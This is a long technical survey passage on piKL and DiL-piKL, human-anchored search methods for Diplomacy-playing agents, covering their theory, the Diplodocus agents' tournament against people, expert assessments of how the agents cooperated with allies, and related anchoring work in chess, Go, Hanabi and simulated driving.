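Human data can also help two players settle on the same way to cooperate. In the Galicia and Rumania example, each player scores 20% if their orders match and 14% if they don't, and regret matching settles on Galicia or Rumania by chance. If people in both seats choose Galicia 80% of the time, data from their games can help both players settle on Galicia.

In this small example, the game with penalties has only one equilibrium at $\lambda = 0.1$, in which both players choose Galicia about 86% of the time. Two separate searches will therefore arrive at the same convention, the human one. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the anchor is too weak to outweigh the benefit of matching, so there are two stable outcomes. If each player expects the other to choose Rumania, both will choose it about 99% of the time. The anchor still tilts the early rounds of the search towards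 Galicia, which makes a mismatch between separate searches less likely, but a search can still end up at Rumania.

### What the theorems cover

Jacob and colleagues proved that piKL stays close to its anchor in games with any number of players. If $D_i$ is an upper bound on player $i$'s possible rewards, the average policy $\bar\pi_i^T$ after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi_i^T \parallel \tau_i) \le D_i + \frac{R_i^T}{T}.$$

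The regret $R_i^T$ is how much better the player would have done over all $T$ rounds with the best single policy, counting both score and penalty. With a suitable learning rate, the regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $T$, so $R_i^T/T$ approaches zero. The divergence then ends up at most about $D_i/\lambda_i$, a limit that halves when the anchor strength $\lambda_i$ doubles.

This limit is loose in practice. With a maximum reward of 1, even $\lambda = 0.1$ allows a divergence of 10, while an agent that always stabbed in the example above would have a divergence of only 2.3. The objective gives a more useful limit when the other players' policies are fixed. A player can always use the anchor policy and incur no penalty, so the penalty on its best policy is never larger than the score that policy gains over the anchor.

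Jacob and colleagues also proved a result about strength, but only for two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, if the search runs long enough, the two average policies come close to an equilibrium of the original game, without penalties. Neither player could then gain more than $\lambda\beta$ by changing its policy, where

$$\beta = \max_a \ln\frac{1}{\tau(a)}$$

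and $\lambda\beta$ takes the larger of the two players' values. The number $\beta$ depends on the action that people choose least often. If people choose between Naples and Tunis with even odds, $\beta$ is about 0.69, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ neither side could gain more than 0.7 points. If there is an action that people choose only once in a thousand times, $\beta$ is 6.9. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is then 69 points, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

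The proof first shows that each player's regret stays small, whatever the opponents do. When two players with directly opposed interests both have little regret, their average policies are close to an equilibrium of the game with penalties. Removing the penalties changes a player's potential gain by at most $\lambda\beta$.

The middle step fails in seven-player Diplomacy, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With more than two players, or with shared interests, small regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. There, no player would have done better on average over the rounds by sticking to a single action, but the players' choices may depend on each other in ways that independent players couldn't reproduce. Bakhtin and colleagues report that hedge often comes close to an ordinary equilibrium in practice. The introduction to the piKL paper states the convergence result without the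 proof's restriction to two players.

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used piKL to produce training targets for a Diplomacy agent built on a language model, but its equilibrium theorem is still restricted to two players with opposed interests. The paper argues that such results carry over to games with more players, and cites the DORA paper in support. DORA is a poor example because it beat experts at the two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly among people in the full game.

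piKL is also related to an older model of imperfect players. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, it drops out of the formula and leaves $\pi(a) \propto \exp(Q(a)/\lambda)$. When all players respond to each other in this way, they are in a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in such an equilibrium make mistakes, but make costly ones less often than cheap ones. piKL adds information about which mistakes and habits people actually have. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) draws the same distinction for a related method: a pull towards a uniform policy leads to a quantal response equilibrium, and a pull towards any other policy leads to a different regularized equilibrium.

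The pull towards the anchor makes a player easier to exploit. Jacob and colleagues illustrated this with Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. With a uniform anchor, a higher $\lambda$ brought the policy closer to the anchor and made it more exploitable. *NashDreamer* (2026) says that the related method also remains somewhat exploitable as long as the pull towards a fixed uniform policy continues.

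### Tests in Diplomacy

For no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues trained a new imitation policy and used it both as the anchor and as the source of candidate moves. They also trained a value function to predict what SearchBot's value function would estimate after several more turns of human-like play, so the agent no longer had to simulate those turns during a game. They compared piKL with two planners that used the same networks but had no anchor, one based on ordinary hedge and the other on regret matching. This comparison separates the effect of the penalty from that of better networks.

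To test human-likeness, the researchers checked how often each method's most probable order for a unit matched the human's in 226 human games kept out of training. To test strength, one copy of each version of piKL played 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. In a further test, the researchers filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents: the two original DipNet agents, SearchBot, the imitation policy behind SearchBot, the planner that replied to that policy, the new imitation policy, the regret-matching planner and one version of piKL. The regret-matching scores in the last column vary because each row comes from a separate pool.

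| Agent | Alone among six imitation policies | In the pool of eight | Regret matching in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| Hedge, no anchor | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |
| Regret matching, no anchor | 46.2% | – | – |

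At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted the orders of human players of all strengths about as accurately as the imitation policy did. It scored 21.1% against six copies of that policy, while a seventh copy would average 14.3%. Jacob and colleagues describe piKL's score as 1.4 times the imitation policy's.

The exponential factor helps explain how the agent could score more without becoming less human-like. At $\lambda = 0.1$, an action that scores two points worse than another loses only about a fifth of its relative probability, while one that scores 30 points worse becomes about 20 times less likely. The search therefore removes blunders but keeps most ordinary habits. Jacob and colleagues observed this in Hanabi, where the imitation policy made many mistakes, partly because its training data contained bad moves. A version of piKL avoided many of these mistakes but kept the human conventions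 for giving hints.

At $\lambda = 0.001$, piKL scored 52.7% against the imitation policies, compared with 46.5% for hedge and 46.2% for regret matching, the two unanchored planners. Its advantage over them in predicting human orders was about 6%. The standard error of each score is 1.7 points, so the difference in scores is probably real. The penalty at this setting is tiny, which suggests that unanchored planners often abandon human moves for very small gains in estimated score. Some of those gains may be errors in the value function, in which case ignoring them does not weaken play.

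The opponents in this test were copies of the anchor, which favours piKL because its model of the other players starts from the policy they are using. In the more varied pool, the advantage nearly disappears. piKL scored 32.9% and regret matching 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so chance could account for the difference. With a strong anchor ($\lambda = 0.1$), piKL modelled human play well but scored less than half as much as regret matching in the pool.

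Self-play had moved earlier agents away from human play. On the same prediction test, DORA matched 29.1% of human orders, and the human-initialized agent, which had kept human proposals during training, matched 37.8%.

Jacob and colleagues measured the agents' scores and how accurately they predicted human orders in these experiments. They did not count cross-player supports or stabs, and no people played against the agents. An agent that matches human orders more often probably also gives more human-like support orders, but the results don't show whether piKL was a better ally.

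### Chess and Go

Chess and Go programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, in which a policy guides the program as it explores promising sequences of moves. The search in effect already penalizes departures from that policy. Jacob and colleagues guided the search with policies trained to imitate humans and simulated 50 sequences per move. Search raised the accuracy of predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900 to 1999, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. With the same settings, the agents that searched won about 88% of their games against the imitation policies alone.

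In chess and Go, some planning made the agents better at predicting human moves as well as better at playing. Predictions in chess improved more for stronger players and tended to improve more in slower games, which fits the idea that people plan more when they have the skill and the time. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did, but not clearly better.

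### What the anchor leaves out

The anchor pulls the agent toward human stabs as well as human loyalty. If the people in the data stab readily in a certain kind of position, a stronger anchor makes the agent stab more readily there. The designers would need data from more loyal players or an extra term in the objective to make the agent more loyal.

An imitation policy also describes an average of many people, which can hide how consistent each person is. If people stab in 10% of positions of some kind, everyone may stab occasionally, or one player in ten may nearly always stab while the rest never do. In the second case, a human ally who has passed up several chances is probably safe to trust. An agent that samples from the average on every turn lacks this consistency, unless its anchor policy can infer from recent orders what kind of player to imitate. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized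 Search and Learning* (2022), which tested related methods with human partners in Hanabi, suggests adapting the penalty to each player as future work. It names the large amount of human data needed for the anchor as the method's main limitation.

The objective contains no rule about honesty either. It has a term for the agent's own score and one for resemblance to human play, but none for promises or for what happens to a partner. This makes little difference in no-press games, where players can't talk. If they could, an anchor policy that received only the board and the recent orders would give a stab the same probability whether or not the agent had just promised not to attack. An anchor policy that also received the messages could increase the penalty for breaking a promise, but only to the extent that the people in its data kept their promises.

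## 2022: DiL-piKL and the Diplodocus agents

piKL uses one anchor strength for two purposes: to forecast how the other players will behave and to choose the agent's own orders. In the 2021 tests no value suited both. At λ = 0.1 the method predicted human orders well but scored poorly in a mixed pool of agents, and at lower values it scored well but predicted people less accurately. In October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two purposes. Their planner, DiL-piKL (short for "distributional lambda piKL"), forecasts every player with a range of anchor strengths, and the agent then chooses its own orders with an anchor strength close to zero. They used it to train two agents, both named Diplodocus, and entered them in a tournament with 62 people.

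### A population of types

DiL-piKL follows the same steps as piKL on every turn, except that in each round of the search it draws each player's anchor strength, λ, from a probability distribution instead of using a fixed value.

From the second turn of a game onward, the distribution gives equal probability to λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Bakhtin and colleagues interpret each value as a type of player. A player with λ = 0.1 mostly follows human habits, while one with λ = 0.0001 gives them up for almost any gain in score. They assume that every player knows how common the types are but not which type any other player is.

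Suppose the agent's ally now has the chance to stab in the earlier position, where people stab an ally 10% of the time. With everyone else's play held fixed, a stab would raise the ally's expected score by 0.02, or two points. The four types, from the lowest anchor strength to the highest, would stab with probabilities of about 100%, 100%, 45% and 12%. The planner therefore expects a stab with the average probability, 64%, whereas the imitation policy gives 10%. The next table repeats the calculation for other gains.

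| What the ally would gain by stabbing | Imitation policy | piKL, λ = 0.01 | DiL-piKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 points | 10% | almost 0% | 0.4% |
| −2 points | 10% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| −0.2 points | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 points | 10% | 12% | 42% |
| 2 points | 10% | 45% | 64% |
| 20 points | 10% | nearly 100% | 86% |

DiL-piKL is sensitive to small gains, because the two most score-seeking types will often stab for a fraction of a point. At large gains and losses, its predictions are less certain than piKL's. It gives a 14% chance that an ally passes up a gain of 20 points, and a small chance that an ally stabs at a loss of 20. As a second way to understand the method, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a single λ makes an action's probability depend exponentially on its score, while a mixture has fatter tails, which may fit a wider variety of playing styles and situations.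 They found that the mixture performed better in practice than a single value.

The jump near zero also makes the forecast sensitive to errors in the value function. If an ally has nothing to gain from a stab but the value function overestimates the gain by 0.2 points, the forecast rises from 10% to 42%. Errors of that size are hard to avoid when a network estimates the outcome of a game years before it ends.

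All the types share one anchor policy and one way of estimating scores, and differ only in how they weigh the two, so none is especially loyal or vengeful. The planner starts every turn with equal probabilities for the four types, whatever a player has done before. Suppose the ally in the example passes up its two-point stab. The two types with the lowest λ would almost never do that, so an observer who updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule would now be nearly certain that the ally had λ = 0.1 or λ = 0.01. If the same opportunity came up on the next turn, this observer would give a stab a probability of 25%, while DiL-piKL would again assign it 64%. DiL-piKL's networks receive the previous turn's orders as input, so the anchor policy may still make some allowance for recent friendliness.

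DiL-piKL's theoretical guarantees are limited in the same way as piKL's. In two-player zero-sum games, all the types' policies converge to the unique Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the game with penalties, in which each type does as well as it can given how common the other types are. For seven-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues proved only that each type's regret stays small.

### What the agent plays itself

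The planner computes a policy for every type of every player, including the agent, but the agent plays only the policy for λ = 0.0001 on every turn after the first. On the first turn, the planner draws λ from roughly 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and the agent plays with λ = 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more human-like.

Bakhtin and colleagues chose this asymmetry because a model of people should reproduce human habits, including the bad ones, while a strong player should respond well to those habits without sharing them. DiL-piKL lies between two extremes. If the planner gave all the other players a very high λ, the agent would choose the best reply to the imitation policy, and if it gave them all λ = 0, the search would look for an equilibrium without any anchor.

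At λ = 0.0001 the penalty on the agent's own stabs is almost zero. By the break-even formula for piKL, a stab that people make 10% of the time needs to gain only 0.02 percentage points of score to become as likely as loyalty. A stab that people make 1% of the time needs 0.05 points, and one they make once in a million times needs 0.14. The anchor can still break near-ties in favour of the more human action. The choice of candidates matters a little more, because the agent considers only about 30 likely actions per player, drawn from a trained proposal network. But if a stab is among the candidates and its estimated score is a fifth of a percentage point higher than that of loyalty, the agent will nearly always carry it out.

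The other players in the search respond to the agent as if it were a random member of the population, since real opponents would not know its type. If the agent can gain two points by stabbing, it will almost certainly stab, but the ally in the search prepares for a stab with a probability of only 64%. If the gain is only 0.2 points, the agent will still almost certainly stab, while the ally prepares for a probability of 42%. The planner therefore assumes a partner who is less on guard than the agent's policy would justify, and a stab usually works better against such a partner.

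Any loyalty after the first turn must therefore come from the agent's forecasts of the other players and from its value function. Suppose, as an invented example, that an army can either support an ally's attack or guard the border with that ally. Supporting gives the agent an expected score of 32% if the ally stays loyal and 24% if the ally stabs, while guarding gives it 29% in both cases, so supporting is better as long as the chance of a stab is below 37.5%. An agent that trusted the imitation policy's forecast of 10% would support. With DiL-piKL, the forecast would be 2.5% for an ally who stood to lose two points by stabbing and 64% for one who stood to gain two, so the agent would support the first and guard against the second. An agent that reasons this way will tend to cooperate with players whose positions give them little reason to attack, and to withhold help from the rest, even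 when most people in the ally's place would have kept the peace.

The forecasts cover only the current turn. An ally's revenge comes later, so it can deter the agent only if the value function gives a low estimate for the position after the stab. The same was true of SearchBot, whose search often abandoned human habits for small estimated gains. The difference in Diplodocus had to come from a better value function.

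### Self-play with a fixed anchor

To train an agent, Bakhtin and colleagues kept the structure of the self-play loop they had built for DORA but replaced regret matching with DiL-piKL. They named the result RL-DiL-piKL, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Training updates the proposal network and the value function, which start from versions trained on human games, but leaves the anchor policy and the distribution over types fixed.

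Bakhtin and colleagues trained the anchor on about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, including games with and without communication between players, and gave the network an input indicating which type each game was. They used only the orders of players in the top half of the ratings, so the anchor represents better-than-average players. It learned about cooperation partly from games in which players could negotiate.

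On each turn of a training game, the program goes through these steps:

1. For each player, it takes up to 50 candidate actions from the current proposal network.
2. It runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL over these candidates, with the current value function and the fixed anchor.
3. It picks a type at random and plays an action from that type's policy, with some random exploration.
4. It trains the proposal network to predict the policy of a randomly chosen type, and the value function to predict the expected score that the search found.

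Because the types in the third and fourth steps are random, the proposal network learns to suggest both ordinary human actions and more calculated ones, and the value function trains on the positions that both kinds of play lead to. DORA had needed an extra procedure, double oracle, to discover actions that its network had missed. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the variety supplied by the anchor made double oracle unnecessary.

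The anchor also affects the value function. In RL-DiL-piKL, its estimates are based on later play by agents that resemble people but blunder less. SearchBot's estimates were based on play by imitated people, and DORA's on play by copies of a purely score-seeking agent. Bakhtin and colleagues point to stalemate lines, defensive positions that hold as long as the defenders give exactly the right orders. A value function based on pure imitation will underrate these positions because the imitated defenders make mistakes.

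A similar argument applies to stabs, although the paper does not test it. When a player in a training game attacks an ally, the victim often has a high λ and responds roughly as a person would. If people tend to hit back, the attacker scores worse, and the value function can learn to give a lower estimate for the attacker's position. DORA could not learn this by playing copies of itself. But the networks receive only the current position, the previous one and the recent orders, so they cannot account for a grudge over an attack several years earlier unless the position still shows it.

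The two Diplodocus agents differ only in the anchor strengths used for training. Their names refer to the lower of the two values.

| | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor strengths in training | 0.0001 and 0.1 | 0.01 and 0.1 |
| Average chance of a stab in the example (10% habit, two-point gain) | 56% | 29% |
| Anchor strength played in real games | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Despite its name, Diplodocus-High is penalized no more heavily than Diplodocus-Low for departing from human play in tournament games. Both use the same anchor, the same search and the same four types. Any difference in their behavior must come from their proposal networks and value functions, which learned from games between different players. In the example position, with the same estimates, the players in Diplodocus-Low's training games would stab about twice as often as those in Diplodocus-High's.

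The fixed anchor prevented the drift that had affected earlier agents. In Bakhtin and colleagues' comparison on held-out human games, DORA and the human-initialized agent drifted away from human play. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves with high accuracy while its score against six HedgeBots, human-like agents that search without an anchor, rose substantially. This comparison used the proposal network without the search. The network had learned to imitate an average of types that included a very human-like one, so its accuracy is good evidence that the agent still modeled people well. It is weaker evidence that the agent's own orders stayed human-like, because those come from a search at λ = 0.0001.

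### Games against other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the agents in a population of eight baseline agents. In each game they filled all seven seats at random from the baselines and the agent under test, and each agent's score comes from 1,000 games. An agent as good as the average of its opponents would score about 14.3%. Standard errors are all one percentage point.

| Agent | Score |
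|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| Human-initialized agent, human proposals kept | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| Human-initialized agent, proposals updated | 15% |
| HedgeBot | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |
| DeepMind's best-response agent | 9% |
| SearchBot | 7% |
| DeepMind's imitation agent | 6% |

The last three agents in the table used their original published networks, while the others used a newer, shared design, so their low rankings partly reflect older networks. Among the agents with the shared design, the two that trained with a fixed anchor and a mixture of types finished well ahead of the others.

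The most informative comparison is with BRBot, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained in nearly the same way, except that one player in each training game had λ = 0 and all the others followed the imitation policy. BRBot thus learned a best response to imitated human play. Its lower score suggests that it is better to model the other players as planning a little than as only following the imitation policy. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people are less likely than the imitation policy to make very bad moves, and that a best response can become too specialized in punishing those moves.

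The population favours Diplodocus to some extent. Five of the eight baselines use DiL-piKL, and one of those also trained by anchored self-play. Diplodocus assumes that the other players use DiL-piKL, which is accurate for most of its opponents here, so its nine-point lead over the next best agent may not carry over to games against people.

The search and the training also depended on each other. When Bakhtin and colleagues gave DiL-piKL to an agent with networks trained only on human games, it scored hardly better than with ordinary hedge. With networks from RL-DiL-piKL, switching from hedge to DiL-piKL raised the score much more. Adding an anchored search to an existing imitation agent is therefore not enough to reproduce these results.

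### The tournament with people

The tournament consisted of 200 no-press games, each with one agent and six people. Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High, BRBot and DORA played 50 games each. The human players came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy and ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. The organizers paid them by the hour so that nobody could earn more by colluding.

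Turns lasted at most five minutes. Each game had a 20% chance of ending at random at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913 on. All the players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them. The random endings affected the value of a stab, because a player who attacked an ally late in the game had a fair chance of never facing revenge.

The next table lists the highest-ranked participants and DORA. The Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents and for the country each player drew, since France was the easiest country to score with and England the hardest. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to score ten times as much in the same game.

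| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Human | 4 | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| Human | 5 | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. Among the 48 who played more than two games, the Diplodocus agents had the two highest average scores. Two people had higher averages than at least one of the agents, but one (35%) had played only two games and the other (29%) only one.

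The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Diplodocus-High scored about three standard errors above the even result of 14.3%, so it was clearly better than the average player in this field. It led the best-rated human by two points, with a standard error of about seven, and BRBot by four points, with a standard error of nearly six. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not show conclusively that Diplodocus is better than either the best humans or BRBot. They conclude that it plays at least at the level of the experts in this group.

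Other evidence makes the advantage over BRBot more believable. Both Diplodocus agents scored well above BRBot in the population test, where the errors were much smaller. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports two large experiments with human players in the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which a method combining anchored search and anchored training did better than an ordinary best response to an imitation policy.

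Comparing DORA with Diplodocus shows how much the human data contributed. DORA had a similar network and training loop, but in games with people it scored slightly below the even result and 14 points below Diplodocus-High, a gap of almost three standard errors. The comparison does not isolate the anchor's effect, however, because Diplodocus also started training from networks trained on human data.

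The tournament also had a technical fault. The outside contractor who ran the games ended too many of the first 80 or so in 1909, 1910 or 1911, against the researchers' instructions, until the researchers noticed and corrected the error. The intended rule would have ended about half of all games in those years. The published scores include the affected games. Both the agents and the people had planned for longer games, so the error did not obviously favour either side. But it gave betrayed players less time to retaliate and patient allies less time to benefit from cooperation.

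Diplodocus won with play unlike that of a strong human. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls that as Germany it built mostly fleets early in the game. Germany normally relies on armies, and the fleets left its border with France weak. France could have attacked, but most players did not, because a German navy did not look like a threat to them. The plan worked only because the people playing France behaved as people usually do. In another game Diplodocus, as England, abandoned its entire homeland, reconquered it later and finished in an excellent position. These are one player's recollections, but the German opening is the kind of plan one would expect from an agent that predicts its neighbours will play like humans and has few human habits itself.

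### Later work with the same objective

*DipLLM* applied piKL to a language model in 2025. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model, to play no-press Diplomacy. The model chooses one unit's order at a time, and each prompt describes the board, the previous turn's orders and the orders the model has already given to its other units. The model therefore doesn't have to choose among the huge number of possible combinations of orders. Xu and colleagues proved that the product of the unit-by-unit target policies equals the target policy for complete sets of orders.

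For training data, they let DipNet play games and ran piKL on the positions with DipNet as the anchor. They then trained the language model to prefer orders in proportion to

$$\tau(a)^{\beta}\exp(Q(a)), \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

This formula resembles piKL's, but piKL also divides the whole exponent by the anchor strength, so β = 0.1 here does not mean the same as λ = 0.1. In the example with a 10% habit and a two-point gain, the formula as printed gives a stab a probability of 45%, compared with 12% for piKL at λ = 0.1, because it gives less weight to both the human choice and the score.

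In a population of five agents, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.3 points. DORA scored 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. All the agents played directly from their networks, so Cicero played without its planner and the penalty the planner applies during play. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues turned Cicero's search back on and put one DipLLM among six Ciceros. DipLLM still won more than a seventh of the games. When DipLLM also searched, for ten rounds per turn, its score against Cicero rose from 16.7% to 20.2%.

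The fine-tuning was essential. Against six DipNets, the full agent scored 29.4%, while the same language model choosing orders unit by unit without fine-tuning scored 9.9%. DipLLM also scored 60.7% in a pool with o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, none of which had special training for Diplomacy. Much stronger general models have come out since, so this result is weak evidence of how DipLLM would do against current ones. Xu and colleagues estimate that they used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, though they had to infer Cicero's figure from its processor use. No people played against DipLLM, and the experiments measured scores and survival, not cooperation.

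Other researchers have used piKL to model people rather than as a player. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains AI assistants with simulated human partners, some of which combine an imitation policy with tree search, as piKL does. This kind of model gives zero probability to any action that the search never visits, so it treats an unexpected human action as impossible. *AssistanceZero* therefore uses a version that gives every action some probability.

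The idea has spread furthest in simulated driving, where cars trained only by self-play can learn to avoid each other in ways that human drivers would not expect. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a penalty for departing from a policy learned from just 30 minutes of human driving. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a large model of human traffic as the anchor and raised a standard realism score from 0.710 to 0.741, while the best pure imitation model reached 0.766. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), calls such anchoring critical when a simulator has to reproduce real traffic rather than optimal traffic. In the largest of these experiments, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy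 emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combined 30 minutes of human driving with about 60 years of simulated experience. The car had at-fault collisions in 2.1% of drives without the anchor and 0.7% with it, and the anchored cars kept larger distances and gave way more often. Their penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from piKL's, so it mainly penalizes a policy for leaving out things that people do. The other road users in the collision test replayed recorded human journeys and could not react, so the result shows that the car fits in with human traffic but not how people would respond to it. Driving also has fairly uniform conventions, and half an hour of data would probably not be enough to learn when Diplomacy players trust each other.

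## 2022: How the Diplodocus agents treated allies in games without talk

The tournament results don't show how Diplodocus treated its allies, because an agent can score 27% either by working well with its neighbours or by exploiting them. The most direct evidence comes from three Diplomacy experts, whom Bakhtin and colleagues asked to read tournament games and describe how each agent played.

### What the experts read

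Each expert received seven games from each of the four agents, one for each country. No two experts received the same game, so together they covered 84 of the 200 games, 21 per agent. The researchers hid the usernames and dates and labelled the agents Agent1 to Agent4. The experts described each agent's strength and ability to cooperate, then named the strongest agent, the most human-like one and the one they would most like to work with.

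Bakhtin and colleagues wanted this review because the tournament was anonymous. Anonymity kept people from ganging up on the agent, but it also kept them from learning over several games whom to trust, which is normally a large part of Diplomacy. An agent that betrayed an ally in one game did not have a reputation for it in the next.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
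| Most human-like agent | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Preferred partner | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Cooperation by Diplodocus-Low | Pretty good | Poor | Good |
| Cooperation by Diplodocus-High | Makes little effort | Very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
| Cooperation by BRBot | Capable but overactive | Poor | Poor |
| Cooperation by DORA | Tries, but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |

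All three experts preferred a Diplodocus agent as a partner, but each picked the agent they also considered strongest, so the preference may reflect skill as much as loyalty. The experts also knew they were judging programs, and the review did not include a human player under a fifth label for comparison.

### Diplodocus-Low

Expert 1 called this agent's cooperation "pretty good" and liked it best of the four. The agent made signalling moves and often supported other players' units, most clearly in its game as Russia. Expert 3 agreed, and added that it generally chose the right allies, matched its supports to their moves and even signalled through where it placed new units.

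Expert 1 also criticized the agent because it seemed to "reassess alliances every turn", and so sometimes undid its own careful signalling and support before it could benefit from them. The expert cited the games as Russia and Italy. But Expert 1 also found the agent's reasons for changing sides quite predictable, and thought an opponent might exploit this.

That predictability fits how the agent chooses its orders. With an anchor strength of 0.0001, it nearly always takes the option with the higher estimated score, even if the difference is tiny. A partner who can guess those estimates can also guess whether the agent will stay loyal, and can probably keep it loyal by never leaving a centre unguarded. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody tested it in the tournament.

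Expert 2 read seven other games and judged the same agent "very weak", saying it abandoned its own position for doubtful adventures. In one game as England, it was in Portugal while Germany, itself under siege, held Edinburgh. The expert also complained that the agent missed useful supports and gave meaningless ones. As Germany in the fall of 1901, it supported an English fleet into the Skagerrak, a sea next to Denmark, which Germany usually wants for itself.

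### Diplodocus-High

Expert 2 was much more impressed by Diplodocus-High and praised its discipline in letting weak allies survive even when its adjacent units could easily have taken their centres. This is the clearest report of an agent in the tournament passing up a stab. The same expert wrote that it cooperated very well as Turkey but seemed to pick fights with everyone in other games.

Expert 3 said the agent signalled well, matched supports and played strongly inside its favoured alliance. But if the other player declined, it often kept proposing the same alliance instead of looking for another, and it frequently tried to side with a player who was attacking it. Expert 3 thought this would frustrate a neighbour the agent was attacking, who could do little to change its behaviour.

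Expert 1 thought the agent showed hardly any interest in allies. When it played France, it seemed to accept that a neighbour was attacking it and fight on. The expert called it "practical" and "boring", thought it was very self-interested, and named it as the agent they would least like to work with. The expert added that many excellent no-press players have the same style, but that it would not work in games with negotiation.

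These accounts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish loyalty from cooperation. An agent that rarely changes how it treats other players benefits a partner only by sparing a weak ally. It will also keep seeking an alliance with a neighbour who has refused one, and keep fighting an enemy who might have made peace.

### BRBot and DORA

BRBot, the agent trained as a best response to imitated human play, sent friendly signals to nearly everyone. Some were excellent. Expert 1 singled out a retreat from Warsaw to Moscow in the fall of 1901, which took a Russian army away from the German and Austrian side of the board. Others were absurd. As Turkey, BRBot supported a convoy from Greece to Smyrna, a Turkish home centre. Expert 3 also saw supports that seemed to invite a partner to take BRBot's centres.

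Expert 1 thought these signals would rarely work twice, because BRBot still tended to stab when it got the chance. The habit may come from its training games, where the other players followed the imitation policy, which responds to friendly orders as people usually do. Presumably few people in the data had courted all six neighbours at once, so the policy had little chance to learn how suspicious that looks.

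DORA, which learned without human games, also tried to cooperate. Expert 1 found some of its support orders "pretty good" but thought it failed to account for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and as France, it attacked Italy, its only ally. Expert 3 wrote that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, so it had no chance to learn how people retaliate.

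Players in the tournament noticed something similar. In *Bot Talk*, Tugster and Trigfea63 (2022) compared impressions of the bots with other members of the webDiplomacy forum. One member, 90kicvesb, recalled that the bot in the tournament's second half had an odd tendency to open to Armenia and Silesia as Russia, which threatens Turkey and Germany on the first turn. The bot was probably DORA, which had an opening as Russia that Expert 1 called "bonkers", but the forum members did not know which agent they had faced.

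### How far to trust the disagreements

Expert 2 had a low opinion of Diplodocus-Low, but the agent scored almost as well as Diplodocus-High over the whole tournament. Expert 2 received only seven games, which may have included some of the agent's worst. The agent averaged 26% over 50 games with a standard error of four points, which implies a standard error of about eleven points over seven games. Roughly one in six sets of seven games would therefore average below 15%, no better than an ordinary player's score.

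The experts also seem to have applied different standards. Experts 1 and 3 saw useful signals, but Expert 2 saw "meaningless signaling supports". A support that changes nothing on the board can be a useful signal or meaningless, depending on whether the other player understands it, and an order record doesn't show whether they did. Expert 2 also thought the agent's risky play generally failed, while Expert 1 praised how it fought back from positions that looked lost.

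Comparisons with the two weaker agents, BRBot and DORA, have another problem. In *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, a forum thread for the event, a member of the research team explained that baseline bots replaced the main one in the second half. The contractor's mistake, which ended many games too early, affected roughly the first 80 of the 200 games. Most of the Diplodocus games therefore probably came from the affected period, and few or none of the BRBot and DORA games did. If so, players stabbed by Diplodocus had less time to retaliate than players stabbed by DORA, and some of Diplodocus's alliances never reached the stage when a stab is most tempting.

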